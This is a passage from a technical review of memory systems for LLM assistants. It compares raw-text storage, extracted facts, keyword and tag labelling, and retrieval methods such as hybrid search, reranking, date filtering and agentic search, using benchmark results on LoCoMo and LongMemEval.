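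The same paper comes closest to distinguishing information lost in storage from information that search fails to find. It uses MEME, a test built around facts that change and depend on one another. The researchers bypassed each system's search and used the answer key to pick the most useful items from its entire store. When the model was given the original evidence instead, it scored 61.6%. The two systems that keep raw text, MemMachine and the paper's own RAW-RAG, came within about four points of that score, while systems that store rewritten text fell further behind. Information lost in storage can't explain the whole shortfall, because RAW-RAG had discarded nothing and still scored lower than the original evidence.

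### Writing less often

Two systems from 2026 report gains from better writing, which seems to count against raw storage. Both, however, keep the raw text as well.

Dai and colleagues designed RecMem to call a language model only when a topic keeps coming up. It saves every round with an embedding. When a new round arrives, the program counts the stored rounds that resemble it (on LoCoMo, those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). If there are five or more, a model summarizes the group, then rereads the original rounds and saves facts that the summary left out. If the new round closely matches an existing summary, the model updates that summary instead. A remark the user makes only once, such as "I eat fish now", would probably never trigger a model call, but the raw round would still be in the store.

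With GPT-4.1-mini, RecMem scored 81.1% on LoCoMo, compared with 62.9% for Mem0 and 68.8% for A-Mem. It used about 193,000 tokens to build each conversation's memory, compared with about 1.5 million for Mem0. When the researchers removed the raw rounds, accuracy fell to 51.9%. Removing the facts lowered it to 70.6%, and removing the summaries lowered it only to 79.9%. The extracted facts seem to add something to raw text here, although removing them also left the model with fewer items to read.

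LycheeMemory V2, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), extracts facts from whole segments of conversation instead of single turns. To decide where a segment ends, it measures how far each new round departs from the current topic:

$$s_t = 1 - \max\big(\cos(e_t, c),\ \cos(e_t, h)\big)$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of the new round, $c$ is the average embedding of the segment so far, and $h$ is the embedding of the previous round. If the user moves from Lisbon hotels to a broken printer, both cosines are low and $s_t$ is high. The program combines $s_t$ with the segment's length and how much the new round would reduce the segment's coherence, and starts a new segment when the combined score is high enough. A model then turns the finished segment into records, replacing pronouns with names and "last Monday" with a date.

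The system scored 89.2% on LoCoMo. When it extracted after every turn instead, it scored 81.9% and used four times as many tokens. It scored 82.4% when the conversation was cut into fixed-length windows, and 80.8% when summaries replaced the detailed records. These drops of seven or eight points are good evidence that segment boundaries and detail matter within this design. The largest drop, to 66.6%, came from removing the search steps that merge, rerank and diversify the results. That lends some support to Yuan and colleagues' conclusion, though removing three steps at once is a drastic change.

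*RecMem* and *LycheeMemory V2* both compared their systems with a weak version of raw storage. The RAG baseline in *RecMem* used chunks of about 2,048 tokens and scored 54.4% on LoCoMo with GPT-4.1-mini. *LycheeMemory V2* lists identical RAG scores in every category, so it presumably reused them. RAW-RAG, which uses 256-token windows and a reranker, scored 93.7% with the same answering model. That is slightly above the ceiling Penfield Labs calculated, which may mean the judge was lenient, but leniency is unlikely to explain a 39-point gap. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* reviewed 14 earlier works and found similar weaknesses in several of their RAG baselines, such as overly large chunks or no reranking.

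RAW-RAG ranked first among the memory systems in six of seven comparisons across four benchmarks. Its lead on LongMemEval was only 0.13 points, less than one question out of 500. It is safer to conclude that well-searched raw text matches the best of the more elaborate systems and takes much less processing to store.

### Searching raw text with a goal

Zheng and colleagues argue more broadly for leaving conversations uncompressed until the user asks a question. Their agent, SUMER, can search a store of individual messages repeatedly, by meaning or keyword, before it submits an answer. Each result comes with the two messages before it and the two after. They trained the agent by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that the judge accepted and that closely matched the reference wording.

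The trained agent scored 66.8% on the held-out LoCoMo conversations, compared with 46.7% for full context and 37.7% for Mem0 with the same model. Before training, the agent scored 48.6%, so most of its lead over full context came from learning to search. The other systems weren't trained this way, so the experiment doesn't show how well a trained agent would do with a store of extracted facts.

Raw text also did poorly in this study when the search was crude. A baseline that retrieved only one 500-token chunk, which might not contain the answer, scored 35.8%, slightly below Mem0.

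### Where extraction still has an advantage

Extracted facts did better than raw chunks in one of An's tests, which used artificial conversations. Each important fact in them was a single clear statement of a kind the extractor was designed to find. On questions that combined several such facts, the pass rate was 81% with extracted facts and about 25% with raw chunks. A booking assistant that always needs the same few details may be closer to this case than to open-ended chat.

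Storing extracted facts also led to fewer false memories than storing raw conversation, though both did badly. On LoCoMo's adversarial questions, the model correctly declined to answer 15.0% of the time with extracted facts and 6.5% with raw chunks. Raw text tends to contain the misleading detail that the question is built around, and the model repeats it.

Each question also cost less with extracted items because the prompts were shorter. But extracted items produced fewer correct answers, so the cost per thousand correct answers was nearly the same, at $11.9 for extracted items and $12.5 for chunks.

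The simplest compromise is to store the raw conversation together with extracted facts or summaries. In An's experiment, adding extracted items to the raw chunks gave 42.5% on LoCoMo's harder questions, not significantly different from the 43.9% for chunks alone. But on MemoryAgentBench, adding summaries to RAW-RAG lowered its score by 5.8 points, with most of the drop on questions about conflicting information. Keeping the full conversation also takes more storage and leaves more private material in the store, which these accuracy scores don't measure.

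## Do keywords and tags make a memory easier to find?

Keywords and tags can make a memory easier to find, depending on how the program uses them. In LongMemEval's direct test, adding keywords to the text of a short memory item made it harder to find. Topics and other labels have worked better for narrowing the search, as long as there are limits on how freely the model can create new ones.

A keyword is a term that comes from one item or describes it, such as "fish" for the user's message in June. A tag is a broad category that many items can share, such as "food". A language model usually generates both when the item is stored. The program can then embed them along with the item's text, which changes how similar the item looks to a given question. It can also filter by them, for example by searching only items tagged "food" when the user asks for a restaurant, or include them beside the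 item in the prompt for the answering model to read.

A label may work well in one of these roles and badly in another. If the June message lacks the tag "food", a filter on that tag will exclude the message, but a program that only mixes tags into embeddings might just lower the message's score a little.

### How A-Mem builds a note

A-Mem includes keywords and tags in each memory's embedding and also shows them to the model that answers questions. It borrows from the Zettelkasten method of writing each idea on its own card and linking related cards. A-Mem stores each memory as a note with seven parts: the original message ($c_i$), its time, a list of keywords ($K_i$), a list of tags ($G_i$), a one-sentence description ($X_i$), an embedding ($e_i$) and links to other notes.

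When a message arrives, a language model generates the keywords, tags and description. The developers' prompt calls for at least three keywords, with the most important first and without speakers' names or times. It also calls for at least three tags, which should cover the subject, format and type of the content. The program then embeds the message and all three additions together:

$$e_i = f_{\text{enc}}[\text{concat}(c_i, K_i, G_i, X_i)]$$

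The time is part of the note but not of the embedding. For the June message, the note might look like this:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Content | "I eat fish now." |
| Time | June |
| Keywords | fish, eating, diet |
| Tags | food, personal preference, conversation |
| Description | The user says that she has started eating fish. |
| Embedding | One list of numbers for the content, keywords, tags and description together |
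| Links | The March note, "I'm vegetarian, and I'm planning a trip to Lisbon." |

The program finds possible links by comparing the new note's embedding with those of all existing notes. It gives the closest notes to the model, which decides which ones to link. The model may also rewrite their descriptions, keywords and tags, but the original messages don't change. In June it might change the description of the March note to "The user was vegetarian in March but later began eating fish". If the program then recomputes that note's embedding, it could retrieve the March note as well when the user later asks about fish.

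The paper's equations show one model call for the links and another for each neighbouring note. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of the computations inside models as they handle memories, reports that the released code is simpler. It makes two calls per message, one to build the note and one to handle both links and rewriting.

The program embeds each question and retrieves the notes with the highest cosine similarity to it. An example in the paper's appendix suggests how the extra text could help. Dave writes "I've taken up photography", and the question is which hobby he picked up. His message doesn't contain the word "hobby", but the model's description and tags for it do. The same note also has "conversation" as both a keyword and a tag, which can't help distinguish it from other notes because the label fits almost any message.

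### What A-Mem's ablation leaves out

An ablation removes parts of a system to see how much each one contributes. The test in *A-MEM* removed the links and the rewriting, with these F1 scores on LoCoMo for GPT-4o-mini:

| Question type | Neither | Links only | Links and rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 9.65 | 21.35 | 27.02 |
| Temporal | 24.55 | 31.24 | 45.85 |
| Open-domain | 7.77 | 10.13 | 12.14 |
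| Single-hop | 13.28 | 39.17 | 44.65 |
| Adversarial | 15.32 | 44.16 | 50.03 |

The paper lists the rise from 24.55 to 45.85 under "multi-hop", but it appears here as temporal because the row names correct the swap described earlier.

All three versions of the system kept the keywords and tags, so the table doesn't show what they contribute. The paper reports no test without them, in either the main text or the appendix. The gain from rewriting doesn't show their effect either, because rewriting can also change a note's description, and better descriptions alone might explain the whole gain.

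The scores in the "neither" column are also oddly low. Those notes still held the original messages, and the program could still search them, yet the system scored only 13.28 on single-hop questions. The same model scored 40.36 with the entire conversation in its prompt. Perhaps the keywords, tags and descriptions made the notes hard to search, which would be evidence against adding them. Or the stripped version may have differed from the full one in some other way. In either case, the stripped version is a poor substitute for an ordinary search of the raw messages.

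### Keywords as keys on LongMemEval

Wu and colleagues ran a test that A-Mem's developers did not, adding extra words to the key while leaving the value unchanged. The answering model never saw the extra words, so any difference in the results comes from the search.

The experiment used the longer version of LongMemEval. Llama 3.1 8B extracted keyphrases (keywords of one or more words) and facts from the user's messages. Each combined key consists of this extracted text followed by the original, embedded together. The table gives recall@5 and GPT-4o's accuracy when it read the top five items.

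| Key | Rounds: recall@5 | Rounds: accuracy | Sessions: recall@5 | Sessions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.582 | 61.5% | 0.706 | 67.0% |
| Keyphrases | 0.282 | 42.5% | 0.482 | 61.8% |
| Text and keyphrases | 0.478 | 54.1% | 0.710 | 66.5% |
| Facts | 0.530 | 58.8% | 0.642 | 64.4% |
| Text and facts | 0.644 | 65.7% | 0.732 | 71.4% |

Keyphrases alone did badly, which isn't surprising, since they discard most of the text. Adding them to the full text of a round lowered recall by about 10 points and accuracy by about 7, while adding them to whole sessions made almost no difference. Adding facts helped for both rounds and sessions.

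A likely reason is that keyphrases describe the main topic, while LongMemEval's questions are often about something the user mentioned in passing. As a simplified example, suppose each embedding has two numbers, the first for car insurance and the second for buying a car. In one round the user asks about insurance and mentions that she has just bought a car, so the text's embedding is (0.8, 0.6). A later question about the purchase has the embedding (0, 1), so its cosine similarity to the text is 0.6.

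The keyphrases for this round might be "car insurance; premiums; coverage", with the embedding (1, 0). If adding them moves the round's embedding halfway towards theirs, to (0.9, 0.3), the similarity to the question falls by almost half:

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.3^2}} \approx 0.32$$

The fact "The user bought a car" has the embedding (0, 1). Adding it in the same way moves the round to (0.4, 0.8) and raises the similarity to 0.89. A few keyphrases make up a much smaller part of a long session, and if they move its embedding only a twentieth of the way, the similarity drops from 0.60 to 0.58. Real embedding networks don't simply average their inputs, but the same pull towards the main topic could explain why keyphrases hurt the retrieval of rounds but not of sessions.

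The prompts may have widened the gap between keyphrases and facts. The researchers asked for only a list of keyphrases, but their prompt for facts specified personal information, events, preferences, numbers, places and dates, and included ten worked examples. A stronger model than Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, might also produce more useful keyphrases if instructed to pick out what users reveal about themselves.

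Adding keyphrases also made rounds harder to retrieve with other search methods, though the effect was smaller. Recall@5 fell from 0.472 to 0.453 with BM25, and from 0.589 to 0.546 with Contriever, another embedding model. For sessions, Contriever's recall rose slightly, from 0.723 to 0.740.

Adding facts probably helps, but perhaps by less than the main table suggests. The table gives a recall of 0.582 for rounds with their text as the key, while an appendix gives 0.660, apparently with the same embedding model. If 0.660 is right, adding facts lowered recall slightly, and keyphrases did even more harm. But facts raised recall with BM25, from 0.472 to 0.554, and with Contriever, from 0.589 to 0.612. They also raised the accuracy of five other answering models by 0.4 to 4.4 points.

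Wu and colleagues also tried giving the extracted text its own keys, so a search could find a round by either its text or its keyphrases. This did worse than merging everything into one key. Recall@5 for rounds was 0.386 with separate keyphrase keys and 0.478 with merged ones, and for facts it was 0.478 and 0.644. They suggest that separate keys make the index too large. If the model extracts $m$ pieces from each item, the index has $m + 1$ times as many entries, and more of them can outrank the right one.

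A-Mem also adds keywords and tags to short messages before embedding them, and these results give some reason to doubt that they help. Its one-sentence descriptions are closer to LongMemEval's facts and may help more. A test that embedded each message with only its description, and then with only its keywords and tags, would show which of them improves retrieval.

### Labels as addresses

Two systems from 2026 use labels to decide which items to consider in the first place. In EnSIMem, a model divides each session into episodes, which are runs of consecutive turns about one subject. It then writes index records in a fixed form:

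$$[\text{entity}]\,[\text{type}]\,[\text{property} : \text{value}] \rightarrow \text{episode}$$

The June message might produce the record [user] [person] [diet : eats fish], with a link to the episode where she said it. In September, a model turns the restaurant request into one or more requirements in the same form, such as [user] [person] [diet : unknown]. The program looks up matching records and follows their links, so it can find both the March and June episodes even though neither mentions a restaurant. The answering model reads the original turns from those episodes, and the developers instruct it in the prompt not to treat the records as evidence.

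Meng and colleagues report that EnSIMem scores 90.6% on LoCoMo and 92.8% on LongMemEval with GPT-4.1-mini as the answering model. They also tested its structured index against dense retrieval of whole episodes on a subset of LoCoMo, where EnSIMem scored 96.59% and dense retrieval scored 86.36%.

The two versions had the same answering model and judge, but they differed in more than the index. EnSIMem also used a model to plan each search, could fall back on a dense search, and had a flexible limit on how many episodes it retrieved. The flexible limit seems to matter little, because a fixed limit of eight episodes scored 95.45%. But having a model work out what a question requires might also improve an ordinary dense search, and the experiment didn't test that combination.

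The subset was also small. Its size isn't stated, but every score in these tests is a multiple of 1/88, so it probably had 88 questions. If so, EnSIMem answered 85 correctly and dense retrieval answered 76, a gap that is probably more than chance. The judge was told to accept a longer answer if it "touches the same topic" as the reference. This leniency may have inflated both scores, though it applied equally to both versions.

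The same subset gives a hint about how broad a label should be. Meng and colleagues varied the property names from narrow ones, close to the speaker's own words, to very broad ones such as "fact":

| Property names | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Narrow | 92.05% |
| Fairly broad (EnSIMem's setting) | 96.59% |
| Broader, with more actions merged into "activity" | 95.45% |
| Very broad | 90.91% |

This pattern makes sense. If the only property in the record of a helicopter flight to Chicago is "took a helicopter to", a question about how someone travelled there may not match it. If the property is "activity", the record matches, but so do hundreds of others. However, the results differ by at most five questions, and the developers may have chosen their setting because it did best on this subset.

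Planning also makes EnSIMem slow. EnSIMem takes 14.4 seconds on average to answer a LoCoMo question, including 10.3 seconds to plan the search.

*KITE* (2026) describes a system that goes further and uses no embeddings at all. A model labels each stored fact with one to three topics, along with any people, objects, places and events involved. For each label, the program keeps a list of the items that carry it. A model then turns each question into a search plan, and the program combines the lists. Items must match every type of label in the plan, but any one of several alternatives within a type is enough. For the restaurant request, the plan might produce these candidates:

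$$C = P_{\text{participant}}[\text{user}] \cap \big(P_{\text{topic}}[\text{diet}] \cup P_{\text{topic}}[\text{restaurants}]\big)$$

Here $P_{\text{topic}}[\text{diet}]$ is the list of items with the topic "diet". Both statements about the user's diet should be in $C$, however they are worded. The program then ranks the candidates with fixed weights, such as 3 points for an exact topic match and 2 for an exact match on a named entity. Because the labels may miss details such as rare names and numbers, the program also runs a word search over the store and merges the two rankings.

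*KITE* includes a better-controlled comparison than EnSIMem's. The researchers kept the stored items, the answering model's settings and the amount of retrieved text the same, and changed only the search:

| Search | LoCoMo | LongMemEval, shorter version |
|---|---|---|
| Dense retrieval | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| BM25 | 81.3% | 72.4% |
| Dense and BM25 combined | 87.8% | 78.0% |
| KITE | 93.5% | 86.0% |

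A lead of 6 to 8 points over the combined search is large enough to take seriously. But GPT-4.1-mini both answered the questions and judged the answers, and 93.5% is almost exactly the ceiling implied by the audit of LoCoMo's answer key. KITE also had a model interpret each question before searching, so part of the gain may come from that planning, which was also the main weakness of the EnSIMem test.

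Removing the labels for people, objects, places and events, and keeping only the topics, lowered KITE's LoCoMo score from 93.5% to 90.0%. Removing the word search lowered it to 89.5%. The labels evidently left out some of the information needed to answer the questions, so a system that relied on them alone would do worse.

A filter can also fail without any sign of a problem. Suppose the user mentioned fish while asking about a broken printer, and the model gave that item only the topic "technical help". The item would not be in $C$. KITE loosens a plan's conditions only when no item meets them, and here the March statement would meet them. The word search wouldn't help either, since "I eat fish now" shares no useful word with the request. The answering model would then receive only the information that the user is vegetarian.

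KITE did worst on LongMemEval's questions about preferences, which is consistent with this. It answered 63.3% of them correctly, while the published scores it lists for Mem0, MemOS and EverMemOS are all 90% or higher. There are only 30 of these questions, but they are the most like the restaurant request, where the user doesn't name the thing the assistant should remember. KITE's developers attribute the result to the difficulty of matching indirect statements of preference to the index.

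### How tags drift

A model that invents tags freely tends to give the same idea different names over time. It might tag the user's statement in March "dietary restriction", the one in June "seafood" and the one in September "dining out". None of these tags is wrong, but a filter on "dietary restriction" would find only the March statement, which is outdated. A tag such as "lifestyle" can also gradually collect items that have little in common.

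Drift matters most when the program filters by exact labels. If the model has split six items about diet among three tags, with three, two and one items each, a search that uses only one tag can find at most half of them. Drift probably does less damage when the tags are embedded, because labels with similar meanings, such as "dietary restriction" and "eating habits", have similar embeddings.

*KITE* tested four ways of managing topics on LoCoMo. All four started with the same 12 broad topics, such as "family", "health" and "travel", and processed the conversations in date order.

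| Rule for new topics | Average number of topics | Retrieved text (tokens) | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never add any | 12.0 | 2,100 | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| Add each one when the model proposes it | 72.4 | 1,500 | 78.3% | 87.9% |
| Add only those that recur | 62.5 | 1,600 | 82.7% | 91.7% |
| Add only those that recur, and merge duplicates | 58.0 | 1,600 | 87.4% | 93.5% |

Adding every proposed topic gave the worst results. The vocabulary grew by roughly two topics per session over the 27 or so sessions of a LoCoMo conversation, and the search missed more than a fifth of the evidence. This happened even though KITE's standard prompt lists the existing topics, with an instruction to reuse them where possible.

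The 12 fixed topics had the highest recall, by almost seven points. The right topic is easier to find among a few broad ones, but each covers a large share of the conversation, so the program also retrieved more text. The developers suggest that irrelevant items in the extra text made the questions harder to answer. The fixed list still came within 2.5 points of the best version, with no need to manage new topics. It may have had an advantage, though, because the developers chose the starting topics separately for each benchmark, and a general-purpose assistant might not have topics that fit its conversations as well.

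The researchers held the other settings constant, but the amount of retrieved text still varied. Each version also used its own topics both to label the items and to interpret the questions, so the experiment can't show whether inconsistent labels on the items or poor topic choices for the questions did more harm.

KITE's full rules are fairly strict. Each new topic must fit under an existing one and stays provisional until it has appeared in three sessions across at least two different months. A model also reviews pairs of similar topics, with instructions to merge only those that mean exactly the same thing, and the program merges a pair only when repeated reviews agree. The rules are cautious because a wrong merge loses a distinction that a later search may need. In the table, merging duplicates added only 1.8 points to accuracy, a small difference for LoCoMo, but it also added 4.7 points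 to recall.

EnSIMem takes its property names from the conversations, not from a fixed list. Its safeguard is different: the model that plans a search is given the names already in the index, so it can choose one that exists. Related items may still be spread over several names.

A-Mem does less to keep tags consistent. The prompt for a new note contains the new message but not the tags already in use, so the model may invent new tags each time. The rewriting step shows the model the closest existing notes and lets it change their tags, which might make a few of those notes more consistent or give them yet another new tag.

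*DMF* (Stabile and Zimuel, 2026) also assigns topic labels, but without a model, using fixed rules that match phrases such as "I prefer", "currently" and "not x but y". The labels help the program filter items and hide facts that a later statement has replaced, and each label stays linked to the original message. The same words always produce the same label, so the labels can't drift as a model's do. But the rules cover only a narrow set of patterns, and they would probably miss a preference that a user only implies, for example by asking where to get good grilled sardines.

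## How should the system search the store?

No single search method finds everything a model needs, and the best results so far come from combining several. The September question, "Can you find me a restaurant for Friday?", shows why. Suppose the store includes these four messages from the user:

| Date | Message |
|---|---|
| March | "I'm vegetarian, and I'm planning a trip to Lisbon." |
| May | "Which restaurant would suit my mother's birthday?" |
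| June | "I eat fish now." |
| Last week | "The printer has to work by Friday." |

The model needs the March and June messages. Neither mentions a restaurant or Friday.

### Similarity, shared words and reranking

BM25 returns the May message because of "restaurant" and the printer message because of "Friday", but misses both statements about diet. Dense retrieval probably also ranks the May message first, but it should rank the two diet statements above the printer message. However, if the user has often asked about places to eat, those requests may fill all the available slots.

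Hybrid search merges the two rankings. A common way to do this is reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the original scores and uses only each item's position in each list:

$$\text{RRF}(d) = \sum_{m} \frac{1}{k_0 + \text{rank}_m(d)}$$

Here $\text{rank}_m(d)$ is the position of item $d$ in list $m$, and $k_0$ is a constant, often 60. An item that comes first in one list and tenth in the other scores 1/61 + 1/70, or about 0.0307. One that comes third in both scores 2/63, or about 0.0317, so it ranks higher. The formula favours items that both searches rank highly, such as the May message. It does little to raise the rank of "I eat fish now", which only dense retrieval can find.

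Many systems then apply a reranker, a neural network that processes the question and an item together and gives the pair a score. An embedding model processes them separately, so a reranker has a better chance of linking a diet to the choice of restaurant. But it is slow, so programs usually run it only on a shortlist from the first search, and it can't recover a message that the search left out.

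*Beyond Memory Construction* (Cai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests these methods separately and together on LongMemEval. Its system, Threader, divides the raw conversation into segments by topic. The table shows how often the top five segments contained all the needed evidence, and how often the model then answered correctly.

| Search | All evidence found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 69.6% | 72.0% |
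| BM25 | 73.2% | 74.8% |
| Reranker | 76.2% | 80.4% |
| Embeddings and BM25 | 77.2% | 78.4% |
| All three | 82.6% | 82.6% |

With five segments, BM25 did slightly better than embeddings here, whereas Yuan and colleagues found it far behind on LoCoMo. Threader's embedding model is small, which may explain part of the difference. With 12 segments, embeddings were more accurate than BM25, at 87.0% to 83.2%. Combining all three was the most accurate in both cases, with 90.6% for 12 segments.

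*BioMem* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also compared how much of the needed evidence was found with how good the answers were, using 325 questions about medical conversations. A-Mem's answers were perfect for 5% of questions when its search found none of the needed memories, 57% when it found some and 89% when it found all. The researchers warn that this doesn't show that complete retrieval causes correct answers, because the three groups contain different questions. When a question depends on one clearly worded memory, the memory is probably easier to find and the question easier to answer.

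Threader's results don't have that problem because every row of the table covers the same questions. They still support the same conclusion, although the reranker alone produced more correct answers than embeddings with BM25, even though it found complete evidence slightly less often.

A system can retrieve all the evidence it needs and still answer imperfectly. In *BioMem*, an ordinary RAG system gave perfect answers to only 70% of the questions for which it had found all the evidence.

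### Recency and importance

An older rule adds two other considerations to similarity. *Generative Agents* (Park and colleagues, 2023) described a simulated town of 25 characters, each controlled by a language model with a growing list of memories. The program ranked a character's memories with a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_1 \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_2 \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_3 \cdot \text{relevance}$$

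The program scored each memory by rescaling its recency, importance and relevance to run from 0 to 1, then adding them with a weight of 1 each. Recency was $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of simulated hours since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance was a model's rating from 1 to 10, with 1 for something mundane such as brushing teeth. Relevance was the memory's cosine similarity to the current situation.

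Suppose a model rates the importance of the March, June and printer messages at 5, 4 and 2, and their similarities to the restaurant question are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. If the program hasn't retrieved any of them since saving them, and ranks only these three, the rescaled scores are:

| Message | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, vegetarian | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
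| June, fish | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.42 |
| Last week, printer | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The recency term doesn't help the June message rank above the outdated one from March. At this rate of decay, recency halves in less than six days, so after three months it is practically zero for both. This rate suited a simulation covering two days. For a chatbot, a decay of 0.5% per day would separate the two messages better, giving recency scores of about 0.63 for June and 0.40 for March before rescaling.

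Recency is a poor substitute for relevance. When *KITE* changed its ranking to put the newest sessions first, accuracy on LoCoMo fell from 93.5% to 60.6%. This change did not test the weighted sum, in which recency is only one of three terms. LoCoMo's questions also cover events from anywhere in a conversation, so newer messages are not especially likely to contain the answer. Recency seems more useful for choosing between two statements on the same subject, such as the user's diet, than for finding statements on that subject.

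### Turning "last weekend" into a date range

Some questions refer to a particular time, as in Wu and colleagues' example, "Which restaurant did you recommend last weekend?" In their time-aware search, the program indexes each item by the dates of the events it mentions. When a question arrives, a model infers a date range from it, and the program discards the items outside that range.

They tested this on LongMemEval's temporal-reasoning questions, with GPT-4o inferring the dates. The average relative gain in recall was 11.3% for rounds and 6.8% for sessions, or about 6 and 5 percentage points. The average for rounds depends heavily on one of its four comparisons, in which recall@10 rose from 0.550 to 0.722. In another, recall fell slightly.

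The gain depended on a strong model. When Llama 3.1 8B inferred the dates, recall fell in seven of the eight comparisons, because the model often invented date ranges or missed references to time.

A date filter could easily ruin the restaurant search. "Friday" is when the user wants to eat, not when she talked about her diet. If the model turns it into a date range, the program will discard both messages it needs.

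Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory*, replaced the strict filter with a penalty. A small model first decides whether a question calls for a time limit. If it does, the model predicts one or more date windows, and the program scores each item $m$ as follows:

$$\text{score}(q, m) = \gamma(\delta)\,\big[\cos(q, m) + 0.3\, I\big]$$

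$I$ is 1 for an item inside a window and 0 otherwise, and $\delta$ is the item's distance from the nearest window in days. The factor $\gamma$ stays at 1 for the first 14 days, then falls by 0.05 per day to a minimum of 0.3. An item 20 days away keeps 70% of its score, and anything 28 or more days away keeps 30%.

Even this can go wrong if the model uses "Friday" as the time window. The June message would drop from 0.5 to 0.15, while last week's printer message would keep its 0.2 and move ahead. The model would do better to set no time limit, so that the program ranks by similarity alone.

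The researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to predict the windows. They tested it on 408 questions from LifeBench, a benchmark of artificial personal histories that each cover a year:

| Source of the date windows | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.2% |
| Small model, untrained | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.2, untrained for this task | 57.8% |
| Small model, trained | 61.5% |
| Correct windows from the answer key | 63.2% |

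So a small model can do this well with suitable training. However, the model was trained on data from other simulated users in LifeBench, and its windows covered 94% of the evidence dates on that benchmark but only 76% on LoCoMo.

### Links, categories and search plans

A program can also follow links between items. If the June message links to the March one, a search that finds either can return both, but it still has to find one of them first.

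*Mnemis* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added a second search route. The system stores the raw messages along with a graph of the people, places and things in them. A model sorts these items into categories, then sorts the categories into broader ones, and can place an item in more than one category. The first search route uses embeddings and BM25. In the second, a model starts at the broadest categories, picks the ones that seem relevant and works downwards, and the program collects everything connected to the model's selections. A reranker then chooses from the combined results.

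The second route is meant for questions such as "Which cities did Dave travel to in 2023?" One answer is a brief mention of a conference in Detroit, in a long message that doesn't look much like the question. A model can find it by going from "Geography" to "Geographical Locations" to "Detroit". For the restaurant, it might go from "Food" to "Diet" and find both statements, provided it identifies diet as relevant.

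On LoCoMo, Mnemis scored 89.1% with the similarity route, 87.7% with the category route and 93.3% with both. The 87.7% covers only the 90% of questions for which the category route returned anything. Adding the reranker to the similarity route left its score at 89.1%, so the categories probably account for most of the gain from using both routes. The category route was weaker on temporal questions, at 78.5%, because it can find the relevant items without recovering the order of events.

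Building the graphs for LoCoMo's ten conversations used about 53 million input tokens, roughly 300 times the length of the conversations. The developers rebuild the categories periodically instead of updating them with each message, so searching by category may miss recent information.

KITE's search plans achieve something similar with labels. Its comparison, in which all the methods searched the same frozen store, also measured how much of the evidence each one found:

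| Search | Recall on LoCoMo | Recall on LongMemEval, shorter version |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 73.2% | 84.6% |
| Dense retrieval | 78.1% | 90.5% |
| Dense and BM25 combined | 79.9% | 92.8% |
| KITE | 87.4% | 97.6% |

KITE scores 7.5 points higher than hybrid search on LoCoMo. The two columns aren't comparable, because the first counts individual turns and the second counts whole sessions.

A plan can also have several steps, with the result of one search narrowing the next, which helps with multi-hop questions. Replacing KITE's fixed ranking weights with a neural reranker lowered its accuracy only from 93.5% to 92.8%, so KITE's advantage seems to come mainly from how it selects candidates.

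### Letting the model search again

All of these methods choose a search before the answering model has seen any results. The alternative is to give that model search tools and let it keep searching until it has enough information, as Zheng and colleagues did with SUMER. It might search for "restaurant", find nothing about food preferences, and then try "vegetarian", "allergy" and "fish". The main risk is that it stops after finding the March message.

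*Chronos* (Sen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) gives a model both vector search and grep, a tool that lists the lines in a file containing a given word or phrase. The files hold the raw conversation and a list of dated events that a model extracted from it. The model can also limit a search to a range of dates. Before the model starts, the program gives it 15 turns from an initial search, each with its neighbouring turns.

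The full system scored 95.6% on the shorter version of LongMemEval with Claude Opus 4.6 and 92.6% with GPT-4o. The researchers removed individual tools in a test on 116 of the questions:

| Search tools | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Vector search and grep | 94.8% | 93.1% |
| Grep only | 87.1% | 77.6% |
| Vector search only | 83.6% | 80.2% |

Grep beat vector search by four questions with one model and lost by three with the other, so neither is clearly better. But they missed different kinds of questions. Of the 13 questions about something the assistant had said, both models got all 13 right with vector search alone, but only eight and seven with grep alone. Of the 16 questions about a fact the user had mentioned in a single session, the models got 15 and 14 right with grep alone, and 10 each with vector search alone.

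Grep alone also got all seven preference questions right with both models, though seven is a tiny sample. Grep can't match by meaning, but a model can partly make up for this by guessing several words that a relevant message might contain.

This only approximates a test of searching plain files, because the extracting model also writes alternative wordings for each event, such as "picked up a fitness tracker" for "bought Fitbit", to give a word search more to match. When the researchers removed the events and left only the raw conversation, GPT-4o's score fell to 58.6%, but Claude Opus 4.6 still scored 92.2%. A strong model may need little more than the original text and good search tools.

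When the model in Chronos runs a new vector search, the reranker compares the results with the user's original question instead of the model's new query. For the restaurant question, if the model searches for "diet", the reranker may still rank messages about restaurants above messages about diet.

Repeated search can also be slow, and it doesn't always produce better answers. Cai and colleagues tested Self-RAG, an earlier method in which a model decides when to retrieve more text. It took 94 seconds and between six and seven model calls per question, while Threader, which searches without calling a language model, took 9 seconds. With GPT-5-mini writing the answers, Self-RAG scored 76.6% on LongMemEval and Threader scored 90.6%.

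### When the memory doesn't resemble the question

Memories are hardest to find when their connection to the question depends on knowledge of the world. *T-Mem* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions that a colleague has a serious seafood allergy, then asks a month later where to take the team for dinner. The question doesn't mention the colleague, seafood or allergies.

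T-Mem tries to solve this when it saves a memory, by having a model also write "triggers", short descriptions of situations in which the memory might matter. For the allergy, one trigger might be "choosing a restaurant for a team dinner". The program embeds the triggers separately and compares later questions with them. If one matches, the program retrieves the original memory and passes it to the answering model without the trigger. A memory found this way bypasses the topic filter that T-Mem applies to its ordinary search.

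For "I eat fish now", a trigger such as "finding the user somewhere to eat" would match the September question well, but a trigger attached to a single fact counts only if its cosine similarity to the question is at least 0.85. T-Mem also writes triggers for whole scenes, which are stretches of conversation about one event, and ranks those without a fixed threshold.

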